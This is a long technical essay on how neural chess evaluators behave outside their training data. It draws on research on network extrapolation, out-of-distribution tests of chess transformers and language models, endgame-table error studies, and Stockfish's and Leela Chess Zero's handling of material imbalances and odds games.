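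They claim more broadly that a network gives correct outputs outside its training data only if it computes the same kind of function that produced the data, and that a good approximation isn't enough. This is a sensible warning about the far end of Klein's curve, but a chess program doesn't need that much accuracy. An evaluator that returns −700 centipawns for a two-rook deficit is inexact, but it would still keep the program from giving the rooks away.

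### One step that stops the growth

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show that adding one layer normalisation step makes a network's output level off far from the training data instead of continuing indefinitely in a straight line. Layer normalisation rescales all the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. If all the original values become ten times larger, the rescaled values stay about the same, so the later layers receive little information about the overall size of the input.

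Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for some training sets, very wide networks with ReLU-type units and no normalisation step produce outputs that grow without limit. Adding a single normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the output within a fixed bound for every possible input, whatever the training set. Both results concern the average over random starting weights. The team then fitted networks with two layers of 128 units to a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation step made little difference.

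A bound on a network's outputs does not make them accurate. The bound in the proof depends on the training set and can be far larger than any label. The guarantee also depends on the training method. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with normalisation can have weights that fit the training data as well as any others but still give unbounded outputs. In the setting of the proof, gradient descent from an ordinary random start avoids these weights.

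The main chess evaluators limit how large their values can get. An NNUE clips its hidden-layer values, and AlphaZero's value head outputs only numbers between −1 and 1. So outside the training data, an extremely large score is less of a concern than one that levels off at the wrong value.

### Drift towards the average label

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a quite different pattern in networks that take images or text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards one constant value. It was usually close to the best guess that someone could make without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

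c* = the value of c that minimises the average of ℓ(c, y_i) over the training labels y_i.

For squared error, c* is the average label. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, c* is the share of each class in the training data.

The experiments testing this used eight datasets, including photographs, medical images and product reviews. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate the two, and 1 meant it could separate them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally came closer to c*. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

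Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a table of weights and then adds constants called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to the limited set of patterns that mattered for the training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. The researchers calculated what their networks would return if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to c*. They saw similar signal trends in networks with and without normalisation.

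One of their experiments shows how strongly the value of the constant c* can affect a system's decisions. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action in an image-labelling task with ten classes. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. A guess made without seeing the image earns −3.5 points on average, so c* is −3.5 for each of the ten labels and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards these values and the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier that predicted the best action directly almost never declined, because declining was never the best action in its training data.

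The constant c* is not a cautious output for a chess evaluator. If the training positions favour each side about equally, the average label is close to 0, so an evaluator that outputs c* scores a hopeless position as level. A player who relies on that score, and whose other options are all scored as slightly worse than level, would choose the hopeless position.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always move a network's output towards c*. Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier. The altered images were more unfamiliar than the originals, but they produced a stronger signal inside the network, and the outputs moved further from c*. In another test, a network estimated ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates closer to the constant, while adding scattered bright and dark dots raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned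 to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore match a learned pattern too well, which makes the output more extreme.

### How both patterns can be true

Xu's and Kang's teams moved inputs away from the training data in different ways, which may be why their accounts seem to contradict each other. On Klein's curve, a straight continuation gives roughly 7,000 to 7,500 at x = 100, while the average label is about 833.

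Xu and colleagues mainly tested networks on inputs larger than those in training. Some of their networks were trained on values between −0.5 and 0.5 and tested on values up to 10. Kang and colleagues mostly made the inputs stranger without making them much larger, by blurring, rotating or restyling pictures, and their proofs cover only inputs up to a fixed size. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. The same network can therefore give very large outputs for large inputs that match its learned patterns, and outputs near zero for inputs of normal size that match none of them.

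The two-weight evaluator can also do both. With an added constant c, its score is a·m + b·k + c. Suppose c has settled at the average label, 0. If the training data contain deficits of up to two pawns with nothing in return, a settles at 1, and the evaluator correctly extrapolates to −10 for two missing rooks. If the data contain only level positions and a started at 0, the evaluator doesn't respond to material, and only the constant is left. The result depends on whether material varied in the training data independently of everything else.

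### What this means for a position two rooks down

Neither set of experiments matches chess closely. Xu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with at most 32 inputs, each of which could grow without limit. An NNUE has hundreds or thousands of inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the number of pieces on the board is limited. Kang and colleagues studied networks with very many inputs, but their measure of drift is informative only if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar labels on average. That condition fails here, because nearly all positions where one side is two rooks down without compensation are lost for that side.

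Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity also gives an odd result for chess. A classifier that counted material could perfectly separate level positions from lopsided ones, so the lopsided positions would get the highest possible score. But the input an NNUE receives for such a position can be almost normal. In the simplest encoding, each piece adds one column to the first layer's totals, so taking two rooks from a full board removes two of the 32 columns. This seems unlikely to weaken the signal as much as heavy noise weakens the signal from a photograph. They also warn that their score does not always track how badly a network will do.

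For a small NNUE, the straight-line account is probably the better starting point, with the limits on its hidden units added. If the training data include many positions where one side is slightly behind in material without compensation, that side's score should keep falling as it loses more pieces, then flatten out. The score for a side two rooks down will probably be too mild but will have the right sign. If the data include only level positions, the network has no learned slope to continue, so the score depends on the starting weights and on whatever else the network associates with having fewer pieces. If large deficits in the data always come with an attack, the score depends on how well the network has separated the value of the material from the value of the attack.

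Drift towards the average is more plausible in a deep network like AlphaZero's, because the signal can weaken at each of its many layers. Even there, a missing rook may not weaken the signal much, because the remaining pieces still form familiar patterns with their neighbours.

The accounts can be tested by removing one side's pieces one at a time from a quiet position and scoring each result with a network whose training data never went beyond a deficit of two pawns. If the network continues its trend in a straight line, the score should fall by about the usual value of each piece. If the hidden units limit the output, the fall should slow and stop. If the output drifts, the score should fall at first and then climb back towards zero, so that at some point the evaluator would rate a side more highly for having lost another piece.

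## Tests on chess positions removed from training or rare in it

The most direct way to study a coverage gap is to create one by removing a type of position from the data before training. Anna Mészáros, Patrik Reizinger and Ferenc Huszár did this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They started from ChessBench, a dataset of about 528 million boards from online games. Each board is labelled with the move that Stockfish scored highest after spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move.

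The team removed every board where a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards, which arise only when a pawn reaches the far end and becomes another piece, made up 0.43% of the dataset. On the remaining boards the team trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters. It takes a position as a line of text, gives each of 1,968 conceivable moves a probability, and plays the most probable one, even if it is illegal.

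The removed boards resemble the two-rooks case in that each piece on its square is familiar and only the combination is new. But the filter left many boards with large material imbalances in the data, such as a queen and rook against a bare king. So the experiment created a gap in the number of pieces of one type.

The team then compared the network's moves with Stockfish 17's. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal, Stockfish's first choice, in its top three, and in its top ten.

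| Test boards | Legal | First choice | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 | 88.8 |
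| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

The network applied the rules well on boards unlike any in its training data. In the 1,000 puzzles of the removed types, it made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which must stay put because it shields its own king. The network's agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell by almost half on the removed boards outside the puzzles, but by less than three percentage points on the puzzles. The share of puzzles it solved completely fell only from 58.8% to 54.7%.

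### What the agreement figures measure

The network chooses moves and doesn't score positions, so these results can't show whether a learned evaluator would misjudge a board with three queens. They may also be a poor measure of how well the network played, because a position can have several equally good moves.

Two strong players agree much more often on some types of board than on others. Mészáros and colleagues compared Stockfish 17 with the ChessBench labels, which came from an older version given less computing time, and the two agreed on only 63 of 100 ordinary boards. On puzzles of the removed types, Stockfish 17 found the published first move 99.2% of the time. The network's 56.3% on ordinary boards is therefore close to the agreement between two versions of Stockfish, but its 67.7% on the puzzles means it got nearly a third wrong. The paper doesn't report how often two versions of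 Stockfish agree on the removed boards outside the puzzles. If they agreed on only 35% of them, the network's 30% would be a good result.

The paper argues that late positions have fewer good moves than opening positions, which should make agreement easier. Late positions do often have fewer legal moves. About a third of the boards with extra pieces left the side to move with fewer than five, compared with 7% of the ordinary boards. Given these counts, a player choosing at random would match Stockfish at least 14% of the time on the extra-piece boards, but possibly as little as 3% of the time on ordinary ones. The network's 30% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Agreement may also matter less on these boards, because a side with so few moves is often a lone king facing several queens, and every move loses. The side with the queens can usually win in many ways. Only the puzzles are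 designed to have a single good move, and the network lost little on them.

The same problem is extreme on boards where White has two to four rooks and three to 15 knights. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 2.0% of the time and was among its top ten 13.8% of the time. A random choice among 75 legal moves would do so 1.3% and 13.3% of the time, so if these boards offer about that many moves, the network was choosing almost at random. That is a failure to adapt, but almost any sensible move should keep White's winning position, and the figures don't show how many of the network's moves gave up the win.

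The paper's most important omission is a control network trained in the same way on the unfiltered data. Without one, nobody can say how much of the fall from 56% to 30% comes from removing the boards. Some or all of it might appear anyway, because the removed types come mostly from late in the game and the ordinary boards come from every stage. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the 2024 paper that introduced ChessBench, describes several networks trained on the full dataset, the best of which reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues' network reached about 1,490, so comparing the two would mix the effect of the missing boards with a large difference in strength. A fair control would change only the filter. It could also avoid the agreement problem if both networks were tested on boards with at most seven pieces, for which published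 tables give the exact result.

Full games are somewhat better evidence, because their results don't depend on agreement with an engine. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The opponents search for their moves in both games, so an unfamiliar start should affect them little. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network scored 15% against a version of Stockfish made for chess variants. The difference was small against the people and programs on Lichess, where the network was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. The researchers suggest that humans also rely on familiar patterns, so a shuffled start handicaps both sides.

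The researchers now describe the network more cautiously. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, their version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, calls its rule-following robust and its strategic reasoning "more limited".

### Language models on randomly placed pieces

If removing a type of position hurts a network, its play should also get worse as boards become less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues tested this with general language models on 500 positions of each of three kinds: familiar positions that each occurred in at least 1,000 master games, positions reached by random moves, and positions with randomly placed pieces. They measured centipawn loss, the amount by which a move lowers Stockfish's score for the player who makes it. They capped the loss at 1,000 and counted every illegal move as 1,000.

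The models played worse as positions became less like familiar chess. Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns per move on familiar positions, 207 after random moves and 729 on random placements. Its share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% and then to 51.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, and 72% of its moves on random placements were illegal. Two-fifths of its answers there hit a length limit, but it still made illegal moves in 54% of the rest. Both models used little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-5, with moderate reasoning, did much better, but its loss still rose from 12 centipawns on familiar positions to 299 on random placements. The models tested were released between 2023 and early 2026.

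The three sets differed in how often the side to move was in check, as well as in familiarity. It was in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A check makes most moves illegal, so a model that overlooks it will usually break the rules. Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random placements, depending on the model. The effect of unfamiliarity remained when these positions were excluded. On boards without a check, GPT-4o made illegal moves in 32.7% of positions reached by random moves and in 51.7% of random placements.

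The familiar positions also had more material, with both sides keeping nearly all their 39 points. On random placements, each side averaged about 25 points, with a standard deviation of almost five. If the two sides' totals vary independently, one side leads by at least five points on more than two-fifths of the boards. Such leads make centipawn loss hard to interpret, because a player whose move cuts a 12-pawn lead to eight has lost 400 centipawns but will almost certainly still win.

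Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that can search, lost 3.9 centipawns per move on its best set and 53.7 on its worst, with two seconds of computing time, and never made an illegal move. Part of that difference must come from boards where small mistakes do more damage. Pleiss and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by dividing each model's loss on legal moves by the loss of a player choosing legal moves at random. After this adjustment, the GPT models without extended reasoning did no better than the random player on boards with randomly placed pieces. The researchers describe an association and don't claim that unfamiliarity alone caused the decline.

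Checkmates are easier to judge because the rules determine whether a move gives mate. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) tested language models on 600 unusual mating problems taken from Mészáros and colleagues' test material. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 78.3%, Llama 4 Maverick 14% and Qwen2.5 7B none. The researchers then trained Qwen on chess examples in six ways. The best version solved 6.5%, and further reinforcement learning on other chess tasks lowered the scores of all six. These scores rank the models, but they don't show how much the unfamiliar boards lowered performance, because every problem was unusual.

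### Piece values learned from two collections of games

The networks in these tests all chose moves. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trained networks that return a score, although it is a score for one piece and not for the whole position. They defined the value of piece x in position P as

v_x = E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is Stockfish 17's score after a search. A bishop that guards a key square can therefore be worth more than a rook with nothing to do.

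Tang and colleagues trained one network on 6,925 games by Magnus Carlsen, ranging from one-minute online games to classical ones, and another on 7,656 classical games that grandmasters played in 2023. Each set supplied about 12 million piece values. On held-out games from the same collection, the first network was off by 72.67 centipawns on average and the second by 65.45. They take this as a sign that accuracy depends on where the positions come from, and warn that a network may do worse on positions from a different source.

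The researchers report results for each network only on games from its own collection, so the results don't test that warning. Most of the difference in error also has a simpler explanation. The researchers trained basic networks whose only inputs were a piece's type, colour and square. The best of these had errors of 83.19 centipawns on Carlsen's games and 77.99 on the classical ones, a difference of about five centipawns, compared with about seven for the full networks. Piece values probably vary more in Carlsen's games. Both datasets and the best networks are public, so anyone could test each network on the other collection.

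Removing a piece also leaves one side behind in material without compensation, which rarely happens in strong play. In the classical games, removing a queen changed Stockfish's score by a median of about 790 centipawns, and removing a pawn changed it by about 150. A missing queen therefore clearly matters to Stockfish's evaluation, at least when it searches. However, the ratio between the two changes is only 5.14, while a queen is usually valued at nine pawns or more. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's scale is tied to winning chances, which change less and less once a side is a minor piece behind.

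### Endgames with known answers

Nearly all of these measurements use Stockfish's evaluations as the reference. Stockfish also relies on a learned evaluator, and its training data may contain few boards with randomly placed pieces. When Leela's and Stockfish's evaluations of such a board differ, the error could be Stockfish's. Endgame tables avoid this problem because their results are exact.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tables to test Leela on endgames with three or four pieces, counting both kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the true result from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. Slower wins count as correct, so the measure avoids the problem with centipawn loss in decided positions. However, an engine could make no mistakes by this measure and still never progress towards mate, as long as each move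 kept the position won.

Across about two million positions with a king and queen on each side, the first-choice moves of an early network, after only 60 training updates, included 175,623 mistakes. Those of a strong network from 2021 included 3,075. When the strong network could search 400 positions before each move, it made 36 mistakes in the same positions and none in the three-piece endgames.

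Errors were more common in some rare types of position. In the endgame of a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions were draws, and the strong network without search made errors in 2% of the draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Error rates were also higher at distances from mate that had fewer positions. This pattern suggests an effect of rarity in training, but Haque and colleagues counted how common positions were in the tables, not in Leela's self-play games, and the two frequencies can differ. Some rare types may also be harder. Haque and colleagues list counting positions in the training data as future work.

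In one of their examples, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's value head gave the drawing move 0.91, nearly a certain win, and the higher-rated of the two winning moves 0.85. The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. The tables give the true result, so this is an error regardless of how another engine scores the position. The example doesn't show what caused the error, because nobody checked how many similar positions Leela had trained on.

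*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, similarly compares Stockfish 15.1 with a later version of Leela on endgames with up to five pieces. Without a normal search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Drawn positions with a queen against a rook were again the hardest, with error rates of 9.6% for Stockfish and 4.6% for Leela. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it.

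Both sets of error rates describe old networks that developers have since replaced several times. The tests also left out most or all of the search that the engines use in play. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2,850, the highest that Stockfish's rating setting offered, so some of Stockfish's mistakes may come from that limit and not from its evaluator. Stockfish also has no policy head, so the moves attributed to its policy must have come from its position scores with very little search.

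Even with a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish spoiled 2,388 of about 932,000 won positions, or 0.26%. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the spoiled positions, compared with 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly.

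## Chess engines in positions with unequal material

Stockfish's developers have changed how the program scores positions with unequal material several times since 2020. They test nearly every change in thousands of games, and the results roughly indicate how much each evaluator helped in those positions. The team behind Leela Chess Zero has gathered different evidence by having Leela start games without a knight, a rook or a queen. Neither team set out to study gaps in training data, so most of their results have other possible explanations.

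### Two evaluators in one program

When Stockfish adopted an NNUE network in August 2020, it kept its handwritten evaluation formula. MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, restricted the network to positions where material was fairly balanced and used the formula for the rest. The stated reason was that the network was slower than the formula on most hardware, especially in unbalanced positions, where the formula could take a shortcut. In two tests of about 3,200 games each, the change gained roughly 18 Elo at a short time limit and 11 at a longer one.

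A user in the forum thread *this will be the merge of a lifetime* (2020) posted the line of code that set the limit for switching from the network to the formula. The limit was 520 in Stockfish's internal units, in which a pawn is worth a little over 200, so the formula took over once one side was about two and a half pawns ahead. The formula therefore scored positions where one side was two rooks behind, and the program would have scored them sensibly even if the network had learned nothing about them.

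A Stockfish maintainer, also quoted in the thread, saw this as an opportunity and expected developers to soon build networks that "won't work well without the hybrid option", because the formula was good enough for many positions. Those developers would be accepting a coverage gap on purpose. The user who posted the line of code argued that using the network everywhere could never improve Stockfish's analysis. Louis Zulli objected that this assumed the formula was at least as good as the network in unbalanced positions. Jörg Oster, who maintained a version of Stockfish that always used the network, thought the formula lacked knowledge in those positions in particular.

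Later patches partly support Oster. In a fortress, the formula counts the extra material and scores a drawn position as winning. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a fix that raised the material limit as the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move grew. Stockfish tracks this number because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without either. If the side with more material only moved its pieces back and forth, the slower network eventually took over. The patch gained between one and two Elo. A follow-up, Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, raised the limit faster and described the formula as "just bad" in some fortresses.

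The network evaluated these unbalanced positions more accurately, but that is weak evidence that it had learned to weigh material correctly. A network that gave material too little weight would also score a fortress close to a draw, and would be right by accident.

The developers removed the formula in July 2023, which provides much better evidence. By then, Stockfish used it only for positions that a large material difference had nearly decided, and after the removal the network had to score those too. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three matches of 100,000 games each, in which the change weakened Stockfish by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo. The developers thought the formula had still been useful in these lopsided positions because its speed outweighed its inaccuracies.

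This result makes it very unlikely that Stockfish's main network had the two-rooks fault. A search examines huge numbers of positions in which one side has just lost a rook or more for nothing. If the network had scored many of them as level, Stockfish would have repeatedly given away pieces and lost far more than two Elo. The network's scores for lost positions may still have been quite inaccurate, since the search would reject those lines anyway.

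Stockfish relied on the network alone only briefly. In September 2023, Stéphane Nicolet added a function that just counts material, again to speed up the search, according to a patch note quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*.

### A network trained only on large imbalances

In January 2024, Stockfish gained a second, much smaller network for positions with very unequal material. Bandihole's *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev* reproduces the developer Linmiao Xu's note describing it. Its first hidden layer had 128 units. Xu trained it only on positions where the material count differed by more than 1,000 internal units, or about five pawns, and Stockfish used it when the difference was above 1,100. According to the release notes for Stockfish 16.1, its purpose was to evaluate "easily decided" positions quickly.

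The version with two networks gained about two Elo at each of two time limits. One forum user found that it searched won positions three to four times as fast as before but did worse on every set of test problems they tried. Another replied that such problem sets are irrelevant to engine development.

Xu also reported a match that is the closest thing in this record to a controlled experiment on missing data. The small network scored every position, including level ones, and played against a network of the same size that had trained on Stockfish's standard data. Both searched 25,000 positions per move, so speed made no difference. The small network was 318 Elo weaker, plus or minus about two, which corresponds to a score of about 14%.

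This is the reverse of the two-rooks case, because the small network had trained on large material differences and never on level positions. Level positions are the most common type in real games, so this gap probably lowered its Elo far more than a gap in a rare type would.

The training data covered positions where one side was far ahead or far behind well, but it lacked the level positions in between. The small network therefore had to interpolate on material, which should be easier than extrapolating beyond the edge of the data. It could have judged material reasonably across the whole range and still played badly. Most choices in a level game depend on small advantages such as a better-placed knight. These rarely change the result when one side is a rook ahead, so the training data did little to teach the small network about them. The Elo figure doesn't show how much of the loss in playing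 strength came from this and how much from misjudging material.

The two training sets may also have differed in other ways. Xu took the small network's positions from more than two dozen filtered data files, and the standard set may not include all the same games.

Xu's note reports no match in which the same two networks scored only positions with large imbalances, which was the small network's intended role. Such a match would have shown whether standard data leaves a network weak in those positions. The two-Elo gain shows that the small network was good enough for that role, but a network of the same size trained on standard data might have done equally well.

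### How a fortress got past the second check

Over the following year, the developers used the small network for more positions. Linmiao Xu's *Dev Builds » 20240601-1756* (2024) lowered the material limit faster as pawns left the board and had the main network rescore some positions. About seven weeks later, Linmiao Xu's *Dev Builds » 20240723-1724* (2024) based the decision to rescore a position only on the small network's outputs.

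Stockfish (2025) evaluates a position with its small network whenever the material difference is above 962. If the small network's score is between −236 and 236, a little more than a pawn either way, Stockfish replaces it with a score from the main network.

The limit of 962 is lower than the 1,000 Xu used to select training positions. Unless the developers had also changed the training data, the small network was now scoring positions with differences between 962 and 1,000, which its data left out. This gap is too narrow to matter much, since the data covered slightly larger differences very well. But someone created it by adjusting a setting in the search program, without changing the network or its data.

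The second check helps when the small network returns a score near zero for a position with a large material difference. Only that score can trigger the check, so it doesn't catch the network's most confident mistakes, such as scoring a fortress as a clear win.

The code's one other safeguard reduces every score as the number of moves without a capture or pawn move grows. The reduction reaches about 47% just before the 50-move rule allows a draw, so a fortress that started at 600, or almost three pawns, would still get about 320, which looks like a solid advantage. The earlier patches used the same count to bring in a more accurate evaluator, which had a better chance of correcting the mistake.

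### Why the small network was removed

Stockfish's developers usually accept a simplification only after a non-regression test, a series of games meant to show that the change weakens the engine negligibly, if at all. The removal of the small network in May 2026 failed two of these tests. According to figures from Next Chess Move, the version without it was about half an Elo point weaker over 386,998 games at a very long time limit, and about three points weaker over 33,696 games at a short one.

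The developers removed the small network anyway, partly to simplify their work. Keeping it meant training two networks, maintaining two designs, and writing code that could handle both sizes. The small network also lacked the main network's newer threat inputs, which describe which pieces attack which. It still used a plain version of the older inputs, which describe where each piece stands in relation to the king.

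The developer who removed the small network also argued that its scores were harming play. Without it, Stockfish searched 2.5% fewer positions per second on the developer's computer, and probably slowed down more on older processors. The developer expected a slowdown of that size to lower Stockfish's Elo more than the tests showed, and concluded that better scores from the main network had made up some of the difference.

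This argument is plausible at the long time limit but weak at the short one. If doubling a program's speed added 50 to 80 Elo, a 2.5% slowdown would lose it two or three. That would explain the whole loss in the short test, so there is no sign that better evaluation offset any of it. Extra speed helps less when a program already has plenty of time, so the slowdown should also have done less harm in the long test. The half-Elo loss there could include a benefit from better evaluation, but the test didn't measure that benefit separately.

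The fortress game is more direct evidence because it shows a mistake in an actual position, but it is only one game. According to the Stockfish 19 release notes, removing the secondary network increased strength in positions where it had underperformed, but the notes include no figures for those positions. A few days after the removal, Nurnberg (2026) deleted the material count that had determined which network to use (*Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*). The main network now scores every position, even when one side is two rooks behind.

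### Coverage, size and inputs

The small network's failure in unbalanced positions is hard to attribute to a lack of them in its training data, because Xu had trained it only on such positions. The developers may have changed this method in later versions, but they would have had little reason to remove the positions the network was meant to score. If coverage alone determined accuracy, the small network should have scored these positions better than the main network did, but the developers came to believe that the main network was better.

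The small network's size is a likely cause of its errors in fortresses. To recognise a fortress, an evaluator has to determine whether the stronger side can ever break through, which depends on blocked pawns and the squares each piece can reach. The small network had only 128 first-layer units, and its inputs gave only the pieces' locations. The main network's threat inputs supply some of the missing information directly. Removing the small network changed the size, inputs and training data together, so the May 2026 tests can't separate their effects.

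The data for large imbalances could also have a gap within it. A side that is five pawns ahead nearly always wins, so fortresses probably make up a tiny share of these positions. A small network would lose little accuracy by scoring all of these positions as wins. To find out which cause matters most, the developers could train a network of the old size with the new inputs on the same positions, then train both versions with many more fortresses.

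In another case, the developers suspected the main network's training data. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-b1e55edbea57.nnue* mentions repeated reports that Stockfish had misplayed games because of wrong endgame scores. It suggests that the labels, which came from Leela, may have passed on Leela's weaknesses in endgames. The developers retrained the network on the same dataset, but had the trainer skip more positions whose scores seemed unlikely to match the results of their games. They also wanted to even out the piece counts, because the data contained far more positions with fewer than 16 pieces than with more. Wrong labels and uneven piece counts can both occur even when no type of position is missing from the data.

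### Leela without some of its pieces

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. This tests an evaluator on positions that almost never occur in ordinary play, such as those where a queen or two rooks are missing but nearly every other piece is on its starting square.

Leela's normal self-play gives it little practice with such positions. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had a Leela network play 100 games against itself, always choosing its best move. There was about one decisive game for every 20 draws, and most games quickly became drawn endgames after many exchanges. With the more random move choices that suit training, more than half the games had a winner. These games must include plenty of unequal positions, but a player rarely loses a queen for nothing before either side has developed its pieces.

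Leela's developers first tried odds games with ordinary networks and a setting called Contempt, which adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss for a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play worsened quickly as the total missing material and the number of missing pieces increased. Missing bishops caused the most trouble. The networks seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", and neglected the weak pawns that result from not having bishops.

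The most specific sign of a coverage gap in Leela's record is that it played as if an absent bishop were defending a pawn. Having less material should worsen any engine's position, but it shouldn't cause this mistake. Leela possibly made it because bishops are nearly always present in ordinary games when the rest of the board looks like an opening. A network can then predict the result well from the other pieces without learning what changes when the bishops are gone. Leela's developers gave no measurements and didn't test this explanation.

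One solution is to train a network on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes taking an ordinary Leela network and continuing its training on knight-odds games. In these games, the original network played one side with Contempt, and an engine that imitates strong human play took the other. According to Joshi, such odds networks train on about 200,000 games, compared with the 44 million that AlphaZero used to learn chess.

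The developers had expected the benefits to carry over from knight odds to larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero, the new network needed to search fewer positions per move to find reasonable moves, and it improved play most when several pieces were missing. A lack of such positions in the ordinary networks' training data could explain this, but so could another change in the training.

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares knight-odds matches before and after the change, against grandmasters with almost the same rating. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura later tried a larger handicap, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the result. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes the largest event at a slow time limit, held in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025.

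| Opponent | Match or report | Missing piece | Network | Wins, draws and losses for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Ordinary, with Contempt | 2, 2, 6 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | November 2024 | Knight | Odds | 14, 2, 2 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Odds | 6, 7, 1 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | Odds | 7, 5, 2 |
| Jerusalem players | November 2025 | Rook | Odds | 18, 8, 5 |

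Leela scored 30% against Navara and 68% against Liang, a difference of roughly 280 Elo. Because there were only 24 games and the opponents differed, the true effect could be much larger or smaller. The Lenderman match was unofficial, with 15 minutes per player and ten extra seconds per move.

The Jerusalem games are a stricter test because Leela's opponents had 90 minutes each and mostly used real boards, and the organisers took steps to rule out cheating. In the rook-odds games, Leela started without a rook and moved at blitz speed. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and its results matched those of a player rated 2321.

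### A gap in who is stronger

The odds network's training data also has a gap. White was always the stronger player in the training games, so the data included no games in which Black started without a piece and outplayed the opponent. When Leela gives odds as Black, its developers use a special version of the program that swaps the colours before the network scores the position, so that White is the side missing the piece, as in the training data.

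The board doesn't show which player is stronger, but in the training games it was always White. The network could therefore learn that a missing knight isn't disastrous for White without learning that this depends on White being the stronger player. Swapping the colours works because chess is almost symmetrical between them. However, the human plays White and moves first in the original game, so after the swap the network has to score an opening where Black moved first.

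The odds networks do transfer between some handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a bot that starts without its queen while its opponent starts without a knight. The bot had no network of its own, so it used one specialised for rook odds. In more than 400 blitz games at its slower time limit, mostly against international masters and grandmasters, only one player, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, had a winning score against it.

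The transfer seems less successful when Leela is missing two rooks. According to the Jerusalem report, Leela performs much better without a queen than without two rooks, though a network trained for two-rook odds might change this. The developers had earlier estimated a rook at 4.6 points and a queen at 9.0, so the two handicaps are about equal in material. Leela had a separate network for queen odds and none for two-rook odds, which would explain the difference. It could also come from chess itself, because a player without rooks has fewer ways to defend against invading pieces. Leela's developers reported no results for two-rook odds that would help decide between these explanations.

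### Playing against someone who makes mistakes

Leela's better results at odds don't necessarily mean that it scores unequal positions more accurately. A side that starts a queen down loses against perfect play whatever it does, so a perfectly accurate value head would return −1 after every move. It would be useless for choosing a move, because it would score a trade that leaves a simple lost endgame the same as a move that creates a complicated position where a human might go wrong.

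Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, the popular version of this explanation, describes how the odds bots avoid exchanges even when this makes their position objectively worse, and choose pawn structures that human players don't know well. A player as strong as Leela would probably punish these moves, but humans often don't.

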